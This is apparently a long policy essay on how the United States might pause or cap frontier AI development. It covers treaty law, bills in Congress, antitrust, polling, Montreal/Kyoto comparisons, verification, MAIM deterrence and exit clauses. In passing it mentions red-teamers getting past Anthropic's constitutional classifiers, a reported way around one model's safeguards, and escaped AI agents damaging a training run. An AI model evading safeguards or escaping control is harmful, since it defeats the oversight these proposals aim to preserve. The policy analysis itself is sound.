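Even a treaty rarely binds private companies by itself. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that American courts can't enforce a treaty as domestic law unless it was written to take effect directly or Congress has passed a law to carry it out. The Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress didn't pass the law governing inspections of private chemical plants until October 1998. Under that law, officials need a warrant if the owner refuses entry. Letting foreign inspectors into American data centers would probably require a similar law.

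The best precedent for a temporary pause may be the interim agreement of 1972, which froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers for five years. President Nixon asked both houses of Congress to approve it instead of seeking a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A 1961 law requires one of these two forms of approval for any agreement that limits American armaments in a militarily significant way. A president who wanted to limit AI by executive agreement alone would have to argue that frontier models aren't armaments. That would be awkward, because officials have described them for years as decisive for national defense.

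Agreements that rest only on the president's authority don't last well. President Obama joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote, President Trump left it, President Biden rejoined, and Trump left again.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Their majorities from January are 56–44 in the Senate and at least 259–173 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If every senator votes, a treaty needs 67 votes, so 11 Republicans would have to join a united Democratic party. An ordinary bill needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so it would need four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would again take 67 senators, along with 290 representatives. Congress could in principle impose a domestic pause over his veto, but it can't make him negotiate or ratify a treaty.

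The government already has some power over finished models. In June it used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off access to two models for every foreign national, including the company's foreign employees in the United States. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of those controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic switched both models off for everybody. A similar order could badly disrupt a training run by removing its foreign researchers, but export controls are a poor basis for forbidding an all-American team to train a model that never leaves the country. Courts have also become sceptical of agencies that claim broad new powers under old laws.

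The June order is a warning about giving a president more discretion. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*, Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence of a narrow way around one model's safeguards. The company was already suing the administration over what it calls retaliation for refusing to let the military use its models for certain purposes. Whatever the order's motive, a company that has been through this will want any power to halt training to come with published criteria and a right of appeal.

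### Why Trump and Bessent refuse to slow down

Trump sees AI as a race that the United States is winning. He said at the United Nations in September that the country was leading China "by a lot" and would stay ahead, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He also sees the industry as driving the American stock market, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The evidence about investment and share prices gives that view some support.

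Bessent has made the more detailed case, in three parts. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes him making the simplest in September: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." He added that American military strength would not matter if China pulled ahead. Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* suggests he was speaking partly to Americans who object to data centers near their homes.

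Bessent also thinks the companies should manage the danger themselves. When an interviewer mentioned executives who want regulation, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down" (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

His remaining argument is about regulatory capture, in which regulated companies end up shaping the rules. According to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, he told a House committee that such capture by the large laboratories would "stop innovation", and he wants more open models instead.

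The first argument, like Amodei's about authoritarian states, applies mainly to a pause without China. It also conflicts with the second. If the American laboratories all took Bessent's advice and slowed down, the American lead would shrink just as much as if Congress had ordered them to. He can't consistently believe both that any slowdown would be disastrous and that worried executives should go ahead with one. The worry about capture is more serious, and some of the administration's fiercest critics share it.

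Trump has opposed a deal with China less consistently than he has opposed slowing AI down. Stan reports that Trump didn't want an AI safety agreement with Beijing in late September but was talking about joint guardrails by November. The dialogue Bessent described that month still included no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

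### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long. Each company undertakes to do four things:

- monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and poor alignment, and keep them from breaking into other people's systems
- give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works
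- work with an outside auditor or evaluator
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the arrangements

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* explains. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, so two companies could both comply while checking quite different things.

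None of the four undertakings limits how fast a company may advance, so the accord isn't a form of pacing. It is still useful because the signatories agreed that the measures might one day become law, and because outside auditors already familiar with a laboratory would make a later limit easier to check.

### Bills in Congress

Democrats and some Republicans are eager to regulate AI, but they have not agreed on what to do. The Associated Press reports that lawmakers are still arguing over whether federal rules should override state ones and whether to create a new Senate committee. Two of the many proposals would let the government stop a training run directly.

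Senator Sanders and Representative Casar's bill to ban superintelligence would also halt advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times the cap in the MIRI draft. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems during the pause, and people who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. The new department would work with the State Department on international agreements, but the American pause would not require one. Casar acknowledges that people in the industry object to this.

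How long that pause lasted would depend heavily on the president. A president who opposed it could staff the department quickly and issue weak rules, while one who supported it could take years. The ban on modifying covered systems is also odd for a safety measure because, read literally, it might stop a company from retraining a model to fix a dangerous fault.

The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June, has a better chance. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) counts 11 co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would require incident reports and independent audits, and the commerce secretary could suspend a company's development of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could use that power to stop a training run, but only if the administration wanted to. Lau and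 colleagues cite a Politico report that the Democrat Lori Trahan is strengthening the bill, with audit rules for recursive self-improvement, and may go ahead without Obernolte. The changes could win over Democrats who want a stronger bill but lose the Republican votes needed to overcome a filibuster.

Congress may act on chips first, which could make an agreement with China harder to reach. After a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese agent, House leaders of both parties backed adding chip restrictions to the annual defense bill. One candidate that Lau and colleagues describe, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the best chips or renting them remotely. American negotiators would then have to go back to Congress before they could offer Chinese companies rented computing in exchange for inspections. The same lawmakers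 might well support both a tough chip ban and a treaty without noticing that the ban gives up the best thing they could trade for the treaty.

### Why a leading company might want a rule

The companies that support pacing differ on what they want from Washington. Anthropic wants a law on the pace of development and says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process. The Los Angeles Times reported that Altman welcomes a federal framework but has said OpenAI needn't wait for one.

 

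Suppose that waiting 90 days before using a new model costs a company $1 billion in delayed sales, and that a company that waits alone loses another $4 billion as customers move to faster rivals (invented figures). A rule that made every company wait would reduce the cost of waiting from $5 billion to $1 billion. A company that already planned to wait would therefore prefer the rule, whether it was sincerely worried or cared only about money.

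A rule can also hurt a company's competitors more than it hurts the company. If audits cost every developer $100 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.2% of its $46 billion annualized revenue on them, while a rival with $500 million in revenue would spend 20%.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) criticizes Amodei on these grounds. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine, but says the September proposals all favor Anthropic, which already does much of the testing it wants the government to require of others. He adds that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares. Karpf's argument about the embedded evaluators is especially good. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so an evaluator who works beside its staff for a fifth as much will eventually apply to join them. Bank supervisors can do this kind of work because the government sends them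 and can impose fines.

Amodei's November call for legislation partly addresses this, since a law could give evaluators public salaries and legal powers, but people could still suspect that Anthropic would write the law. Karpf and Bessent both fear this kind of regulatory capture. Karpf wants a government that regulates without taking the industry's lead, while Bessent wants less regulation. Self-interest is a reason to examine a rule's details, such as who pays for audits and whether small developers are exempt, but it doesn't show that the rule is bad.

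### Antitrust law and shareholders

Companies can't simply agree among themselves to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a weak defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition was the danger. AI companies that agreed to hold back new models would be making much the same argument. Earlier, in 1969, the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled.

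Shared testing standards are much safer legally than a shared limit on progress, which may be why Altman sees no need for an exemption. He is right that a company's own safety work doesn't need one, but a shared limit like the one OpenAI's chief scientist proposed would carry more legal risk. A law imposing the limit would remove most of that risk. Competitors can also legally lobby together for such a law, because the courts protect joint petitions to the government even when the result would reduce competition.

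Selling shares to the public changes the incentives again. Anthropic's shares began trading in November at a price that reflects investors' expectations of enormous growth, and the Los Angeles Times reported in September that OpenAI was putting off its own offering while it worked on safety. If a listed company pauses alone, its share price can fall the same day, which is another reason for it to want a rule that covers everyone. But a rule that slowed the whole industry would lower every company's expected growth, and shareholders would have reason to lobby against it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh its mission against profit, so its directors aren't obliged to race, but they would still have to face investors who had paid for growth. As pension and index funds buy AI shares, more voters also acquire a stake in the industry's growth.

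### What the polls asked

In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans chose "too fast". Roughly 8 in 10 adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

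Other pollsters mentioned China more directly. A Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 made them choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 8 in 10 chose care. But in a CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in September 2026, most people wanted AI to slow down and also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Very few wanted to stop it completely, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*

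The two views that CBS found are compatible, because the United States could slow down and stay ahead if China slowed down too. A shared speed limit would have roughly that effect. But the poll doesn't show that these people would support a treaty. The published results include no question about one, or about whether people would accept Chinese inspectors in American data centers, a smaller retirement fund, or a deal that China might break. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast could still reject all three. A better question would describe a particular agreement and its costs, and give the best argument on each side.

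The midterm results are just as hard to interpret. One exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress, and voters passed more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centers. But the poll combined the two subjects, and a voter angry about electricity bills may not care how fast AI companies train new models.

Broad support for a halt may also fail to change policy. This week a group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development, modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Polls in that decade regularly found large majorities for a freeze, and the House passed a resolution supporting one in 1983. The next year Ronald Reagan, who opposed it, won 49 states against a candidate who supported it. The movement may have pushed Reagan toward arms talks, but the United States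 never adopted the freeze.

### Why the Senate accepted Montreal and refused Kyoto

The United States has twice had to decide whether to limit profitable industries to reduce a global danger. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed countries to cutting production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. The Senate approved the treaty 83–0. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 committed rich countries to limiting greenhouse gas emissions. President Clinton's administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

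In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein attributes much of the difference to what Americans expected to gain and lose. He uses estimates that were available to the government or published by leading economists.

| Action | Benefits to the United States | Costs to the United States | Benefit per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | $170 |
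| The same CFC cuts by the United States alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion | $65 |
| Kyoto Protocol | $12 billion | $325 billion | 4 cents |

The ozone and climate figures are in different years' dollars, so only the last column is comparable. Most of the ozone benefit came from preventing skin cancer deaths, and it was so large that the United States would have gained even by acting alone. The Kyoto estimate comes from a single economic model and is disputed by people who expect worse climate damage, but it matches what many senators believed.

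DuPont, the world's largest maker of CFCs, fought regulation for years before supporting an international limit in 1986. CFCs were only about 2% of its sales, it was well placed to develop substitutes, and a worldwide rule, unlike an American one, would bind its foreign competitors. Even so, in early March 1988 its chairman told senators that the evidence didn't justify drastic cuts. Only later that month, after a new scientific assessment, did the company promise to stop making CFCs altogether.

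In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. It opposed any climate agreement that limited rich countries' emissions without also setting limits for developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. Kyoto set no limits for China or India. The resolution had no legal force, but the vote showed that Clinton had no chance of getting the 67 votes a treaty needs.

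### Which treaty AI resembles

The one-year halt in the earlier example costs $150 billion. Suppose it lowers the chance of a $30 trillion disaster by 0.2 percentage points if the United States acts alone, and by one point if China joins (both reductions are invented). Acting alone would bring $60 billion in benefits, or 40 cents per dollar of cost, and a joint halt would bring $300 billion, or $2 per dollar. On these numbers, AI looks more like the Kyoto Protocol, because the United States loses by going first and gains only modestly from an agreement.

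If the disaster would kill every American, the earlier valuation puts the loss at $3,400 trillion. The same joint halt would then return about $227 per dollar of cost, more than the Montreal Protocol, and a halt by the United States alone would return $45. So a senator's view of the cost matters much less than whether he believes in the worst outcomes. In 1988 senators had evidence linking ozone loss to ultraviolet light and ultraviolet light to skin cancer. Nobody can give today's senators an equally solid estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone.

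Americans are more likely to accept limits when they can see the harm at home. Before the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987, they could picture skin cancer, and scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The attack on Hugging Face, fears about jobs and a great deal of anger about data centers have made AI an election issue, but the harm that a pause is meant to prevent hasn't happened. The same was true of much of the harm from climate change when the Kyoto Protocol was adopted in 1997. A serious AI accident with American victims would build support for a pause faster than any campaign.

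DuPont could sell its customers another chemical in place of CFCs. A company that stops building frontier models can sell more uses of its existing models, but that is at best a partial substitute. CFCs were also a small part of DuPont's business, whereas frontier models are nearly all of Anthropic's. This dependence makes Anthropic's requests for limits more striking, but it also makes the company less likely to accept strict ones.

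A treaty is easier to ratify when its costs fall on a few companies. The Montreal Protocol restricted CFCs, which only a handful of companies made, while the Kyoto Protocol would have raised the price of energy for almost everyone. Frontier AI resembles CFCs in that few companies build the models. But those companies' spending supports chipmakers, builders and the stock market, so a halt would hurt many people who have never used a frontier model. A narrow limit on AI self-improvement would keep more of the cost within the AI companies, and so stand a better chance in the Senate than a general halt.

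The Montreal and Kyoto Protocols both favored developing countries, but the Senate objected only to Kyoto's exemption. Montreal gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but those countries used few CFCs at the time, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Kyoto's exemption covered China, which senators already saw as an economic competitor. An AI agreement could safely give extra time to most countries, but not to China.

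Obligations that are equal on paper might not satisfy the Senate either. Senators would probably see a level cap as a repeat of Kyoto, because it would let China catch up. A shared speed limit would avoid that objection and meet the first of Byrd and Hagel's conditions, but its supporters would still have to persuade 67 senators that it wouldn't seriously harm the economy.

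## Responding to violations and ending the limits

If a satellite image or a defector suggested that China was violating a treaty, American officials would have to decide for themselves how to respond, because no court could shut down a Chinese data center. Chinese officials would face the same choice about the United States. Before signing, both governments would also want to know how the limits would end.

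A government that suspects cheating can choose among several responses. The last column is a judgement.

| Response | What it can achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation or an inspection | Separates mistakes from cheating | Gives a cheat more time |
| Set a deadline to correct the breach | Lets the other government back down quietly | Means little if nothing follows |
| Suspend benefits, such as rented chips | Hurts at once, and is easy to reverse | Works only if the other country needs the benefit |
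| Resume development | Stops the cheat from pulling ahead | Restarts the race |
| Impose sanctions | Raises the cost of cheating | Works slowly and hurts both economies |
| Use sabotage or force | May stop the project | May start a war |

Resuming development is probably the most believable threat, because a government that thinks its rival is cheating will want to resume anyway. Suspending benefits is the best early step, because a government that turns out to be wrong can restore them the next day.

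### How the MIRI draft escalates

Under the MIRI draft, a country that suspects a violation notifies the government concerned, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain (the Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten). If the explanation isn't good enough, the complaining country can ask an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, for a challenge inspection of the suspected site. Once the council orders one, the host must let inspectors in within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search anyone who leaves. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, call for sanctions or make the violator give up hardware.

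With full cooperation, inspectors could be inside the building about a week after the first complaint. That is quick compared with the months a secret project would need to catch up in Gan's model, but a hidden site with 100,000 H100s could exceed the draft's cap in three hours, before the accused government had to reply.

The bigger problem is that the council acts only by consensus, so China could veto an inspection in China and the United States could veto one at home. Inspections are much harder to block under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the members of that treaty's council vote to stop it. A council of two can't copy that rule, but the two governments could drop the vote. The draft already caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in each country, and each government could have a right to demand that many. The 1987 treaty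 on intermediate-range missiles similarly gave each side a yearly quota of short-notice inspections.

Scher and colleagues propose to partly make up for the veto by having the United States and China each run an independent verification effort, with access to everything the coalition's technical staff learn, so each government would reach its own verdict in a serious dispute.

It could also act on that verdict. The draft lets a member take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware, if it has credible evidence that anyone is building superintelligence in violation of the agreement. Except in an emergency, the member should first try milder measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. It must publish its targets and the conditions for stopping, and may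 not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The other members promise not to retaliate. The council reviews the action afterwards, but the United States or China can block a finding against itself.

Scher and colleagues spell this out because they think a clear threat deters better than an implied one. Their precedents include the Stuxnet computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. But China, unlike Iran and Iraq, has nuclear weapons, and its leaders would find it very hard to keep a promise not to retaliate after American missiles had hit Chinese data centers. The clause is believable against a small country with a rogue project, but much less so between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most.

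### Deterrence without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that governments would make such threats even without a treaty. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who co-founded the data company Scale AI. Like Katzke and Futerman, they think a country's rivals might attack its superintelligence project before it finished, fearing either that it would succeed or that its builders would lose control. The rivals could start by secretly corrupting training runs, then launch open cyberattacks, then bomb data centers, and finally attack targets unrelated to AI.

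The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. No country would try for dominance, because it would expect the others to disable the attempt. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja defend the scheme against its critics. Its main attraction is that it needs no signatures or Senate vote. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests MAIM may be the default, but adds that it is stable only if each side can see the other's projects and sabotage them.

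MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) doubts that either side could do this well enough. Deterrence needs a red line that the other side can recognize. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at fully automated AI research by thousands of AI systems, which he thinks would take months and be noticeable from outside. MIRI replies that this is about the last point at which anyone could react, and that companies approach it gradually. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, for example, and it is hard to say what percentage should have alarmed Beijing. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects governments to use the threat of attack to win inspection rights. MIRI finds this circular, since a government can't credibly threaten to punish a violation that it needs inspectors to detect.

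Sabotage may also merely delay a project. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can go back to the last undamaged copy. Even Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games in MIRI's essay, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but this only slowed their progress. A government that expects to win lasting dominance might accept a delay. To deter it, the other side would have to threaten much more than that government's AI projects, which would make war more likely.

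Better security makes this worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if companies protected their projects well against hacking and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left. Laboratories need better security anyway to protect their model weights. But Delaney notes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that a supporter of MAIM might want them to stop short of the strongest protection, and to build data centers in remote places where an attack would kill fewer people. An American president seems very unlikely to ask for either.

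Delaney also gives the best answer to the complaint about red lines. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but the uncertainty restrains it anyway. An attacker could clarify its limits as it went, starting with a cyberattack and leaving time to negotiate before escalating.

He splits the case for MAIM into three claims and gives each a rough probability:

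- China expects to be left nearly powerless if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70%).
- China then delays American AI by at least six months through attacks (60%).
- The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that the scheme works as predicted. They also imply a 17% chance that China's attacks do serious damage and the United States doesn't back down. In some of those cases American companies would carry on in hardened or underground sites, and in others there would be a war. The probabilities are one analyst's guesses, but they would have to be very different to justify choosing MAIM over a treaty that both governments were willing to sign.

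### When the evidence is ambiguous

Suppose, with invented numbers, that American officials think there is a 10% chance that China is running a secret project. Their sensors would raise an alarm 80% of the time if it were, and 5% if it weren't. After one alarm, the chance that China is cheating rises to 64%. An air strike at that point would have a 36% chance of hitting a country that had kept its word. If an equally accurate inspection also pointed to cheating, and its errors were unrelated to the sensors' errors, the chance of cheating would rise to about 97%.

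The two governments should therefore match each response to their confidence that a violation occurred. At 64% confidence, the United States could reasonably stop renting chips to Chinese companies and prepare to resume its own development, because it could reverse both decisions. A refusal to admit inspectors would raise the suspicion further but would not prove a violation, since a government may also keep inspectors out to protect military secrets.

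MAIM would also make accidents like the Hugging Face attack more dangerous. If escaped American AI agents damaged a Chinese training run, Chinese officials who already expected sabotage would be more likely to mistake the accident for the start of a campaign.

### Deciding when the limits should end

A treaty can also end because it has achieved its purpose. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines how nuclear, naval, biological and environmental treaties end and finds that none of them names a goal that would end the whole treaty once the parties reached it. Most mainly regulate how a dissatisfied country may leave. Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, assumes a cap on training compute like MIRI's and asks what should have to happen before governments raise it.

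The conditions for ending the cap depend on why governments imposed it. Finke lists several dangers they might want to reduce and several possible exit conditions, but matches them only loosely. The table pairs them up, and its choice of who should decide whether each condition has been met is partly a judgement.

| Objective | Possible condition for raising the cap | Who could judge it |
|---|---|---|
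| Keep control of autonomous AI | Proof that a capable system obeys safety rules, or a complete explanation of how it produces its outputs | A council of AI safety experts |
| Prevent catastrophic misuse | A capable model produces nothing harmful while well-paid testers try to break its safeguards | Independent testers |
| Cope with mass unemployment | Each government submits a plan for it | The other governments |
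| Avoid military instability | Each government publishes how it will act abroad once it has advanced AI | The other governments |
| Remove the pressure to race | A single international project replaces the competing ones | The member governments |

Each condition has a flaw. In Anthropic's tests of a safeguard called constitutional classifiers, people spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers, and nobody succeeded on all ten forbidden questions. When anyone could try, several people succeeded within five days. A model might therefore pass or fail depending on how long the test ran and who took part. If the condition were a written plan for unemployment, a government could meet it without showing that the plan would work. If the condition were an international project that had to include a particular country, that country could keep the cap in place by refusing to join.

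Governments could instead lift the cap after a period without serious AI accidents. Finke considers this condition fairly easy to check but open to manipulation, because someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident. A safe record with weak models is also little evidence that stronger ones will be safe. Scher and colleagues want a combination of conditions: several years in which alignment researchers have reliably solved problems, a consensus that their methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious project under global monitoring.

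Finke grades the options on how accurately they track the danger, how easily governments can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and whether they have a good precedent. Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness scores highest on accuracy. A fixed date is the easiest to verify, but it would arrive whether or not AI had become safer.

Finke recommends combining the two. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organization would work out the conditions. Those conditions would then need the governments' approval, because Finke doubts governments would sign a treaty that let outside experts overrule them. If the governments couldn't agree, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end.

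In such a deadlock, Finke's plan would let the United States or China end the limits after five years by refusing to agree to anything. The MIRI draft has no end date, and its council can loosen the limits only by consensus, so either country could keep them in place indefinitely unless the other withdrew. Deadlock therefore favors the government keener to race under Finke's plan and the more cautious one under MIRI's. Finke's plan would be easier to sign, but both governments would spend five years preparing in case the limits suddenly ended.

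### Chips and ideas that pile up during a pause

Factories can keep making chips during a pause, and researchers can keep finding better training methods. When the limits end, developers could use the added chips and better methods all at once. They might then skip straight to a much more powerful model, without building the intermediate models whose faults they would otherwise have learned from.

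The table shows how large the jump could be. The fast case assumes that computing power doubles every six months, as Gan does, and that the computing needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, the historical rate that Scher and colleagues cite. The slow case is invented and assumes that each year computing power doubles and methods become 1.5 times as efficient.

| Length of pause | Jump in effective computing, fast case | Slow case |
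|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12 times | 3 times |
| 2 years | 144 times | 9 times |
| 5 years | About 250,000 times | 243 times |

The slow case is more likely during a real pause, because companies would order fewer chips if they couldn't train bigger models, and researchers couldn't test new methods at full scale. Even so, a 243-fold jump is far too much to release in one day.

Finke would raise the cap in steps, but the steps must be small. If governments tripled it every six months, training runs could use nine times as much computing each year. If methods also kept improving threefold a year, effective computing would grow 27-fold a year. That is about twice the growth before any pause. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used for frontier training was growing four to five times a year, which comes to 12 to 15 times with better methods. If the cap rose fourfold a year instead,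 raising MIRI's cap from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations would take about five years.

Governments could also limit how many AI chips accumulate. The MIRI draft lets factories continue to make AI chips but bans research into better ones. If governments instead destroyed existing chips and closed the factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them. But people would lose access to existing models, so Scher and colleagues don't think the extra time is clearly worth it. The inference-only chips that a group of researchers proposed in October would be a good compromise if engineers could make them hard to convert for training.

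A fixed end date makes the jump worse, because developers who expect the limits to lapse on a particular day can have the chips, data and code ready by then. Finke suggests that governments might have to tighten the limits as the date approaches, which would make them harder to enforce just when companies were most impatient. It would be simpler to agree from the start to raise the cap in steps, so that no single date brings a large jump.

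### The two missile treaties that the United States left

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defenses against long-range missiles. It had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its "supreme interests". President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 without accusing Russia of cheating, and the United States left in June 2002. Bush wanted defenses that the treaty forbade and argued, as Finke recounts, that it "hinders our government's ability to develop ways to protect our people" from terrorists and hostile smaller states.

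The Soviet Union had cheated on the ABM Treaty much earlier. In 1983 American intelligence found a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty didn't allow one. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space, then admitted in 1989 that it was a violation and agreed to dismantle it. The United States stayed in the treaty despite this serious violation, and left only later, under a president who valued the forbidden technology more than the limit.

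The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 ended differently. It banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so inspectors couldn't determine whether the accusation was true. In December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply. It then suspended its own obligations and left the treaty in August 2019. These were standard steps for responding to a violation, but they took five years, and a secret AI project could finish in a fraction of that time.

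Even there, the motives were mixed. American officials also complained that the treaty didn't bind China, which had many of the missiles it banned, and the United States tested one itself 16 days after leaving. President Putin had complained in 2007 that other countries were acquiring missiles that Russia couldn't have. Russia may have cheated for much the same reason that Bush left the ABM Treaty, but it acted secretly instead of withdrawing.

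When a country wants to leave because its rival is cheating, better inspections and a real chance for the rival to correct the breach may save the agreement. These measures can't help when a country wants to leave because its own technology has become too valuable to limit, since it can leave openly and legally. In that case, negotiators can only try to keep staying more valuable than leaving, for instance by keeping the limits narrow and raising them as safety improves.

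An AI treaty is more likely to end as the ABM Treaty did, with an American withdrawal, because frontier models are worth so much commercially. The United States is also the country most likely to conclude that it can build superintelligence safely, and Amodei already thinks companies can build powerful AI safely. China would then see an American withdrawal as a bid for dominance, and MAIM predicts an attack in that situation.

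Scher and colleagues try to make leaving their proposed treaty very difficult. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable all its large chip clusters before it left. It could still be attacked afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. They also mention switches that would let each government permanently shut down the other's chips. The United States would have to give up roughly 15 million chips, which cost about $450 billion at $30,000 each. A president who had decided that AI was too valuable to limit would be very unlikely to give up the hardware needed to build it.

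Finke prefers four months' notice without any surrender of chips. He chose that period because the fastest frontier data center took about four months to build, so a member could respond in time if a country outside the treaty began to catch up. If no outsider could build frontier AI, he would omit the withdrawal clause, partly because of how the ABM Treaty ended. But the Senate would be reluctant to consent to a treaty that the United States could never leave. Four months' notice would at least give the other members time to restart their own programs, unless the departing country had secretly begun before giving notice.
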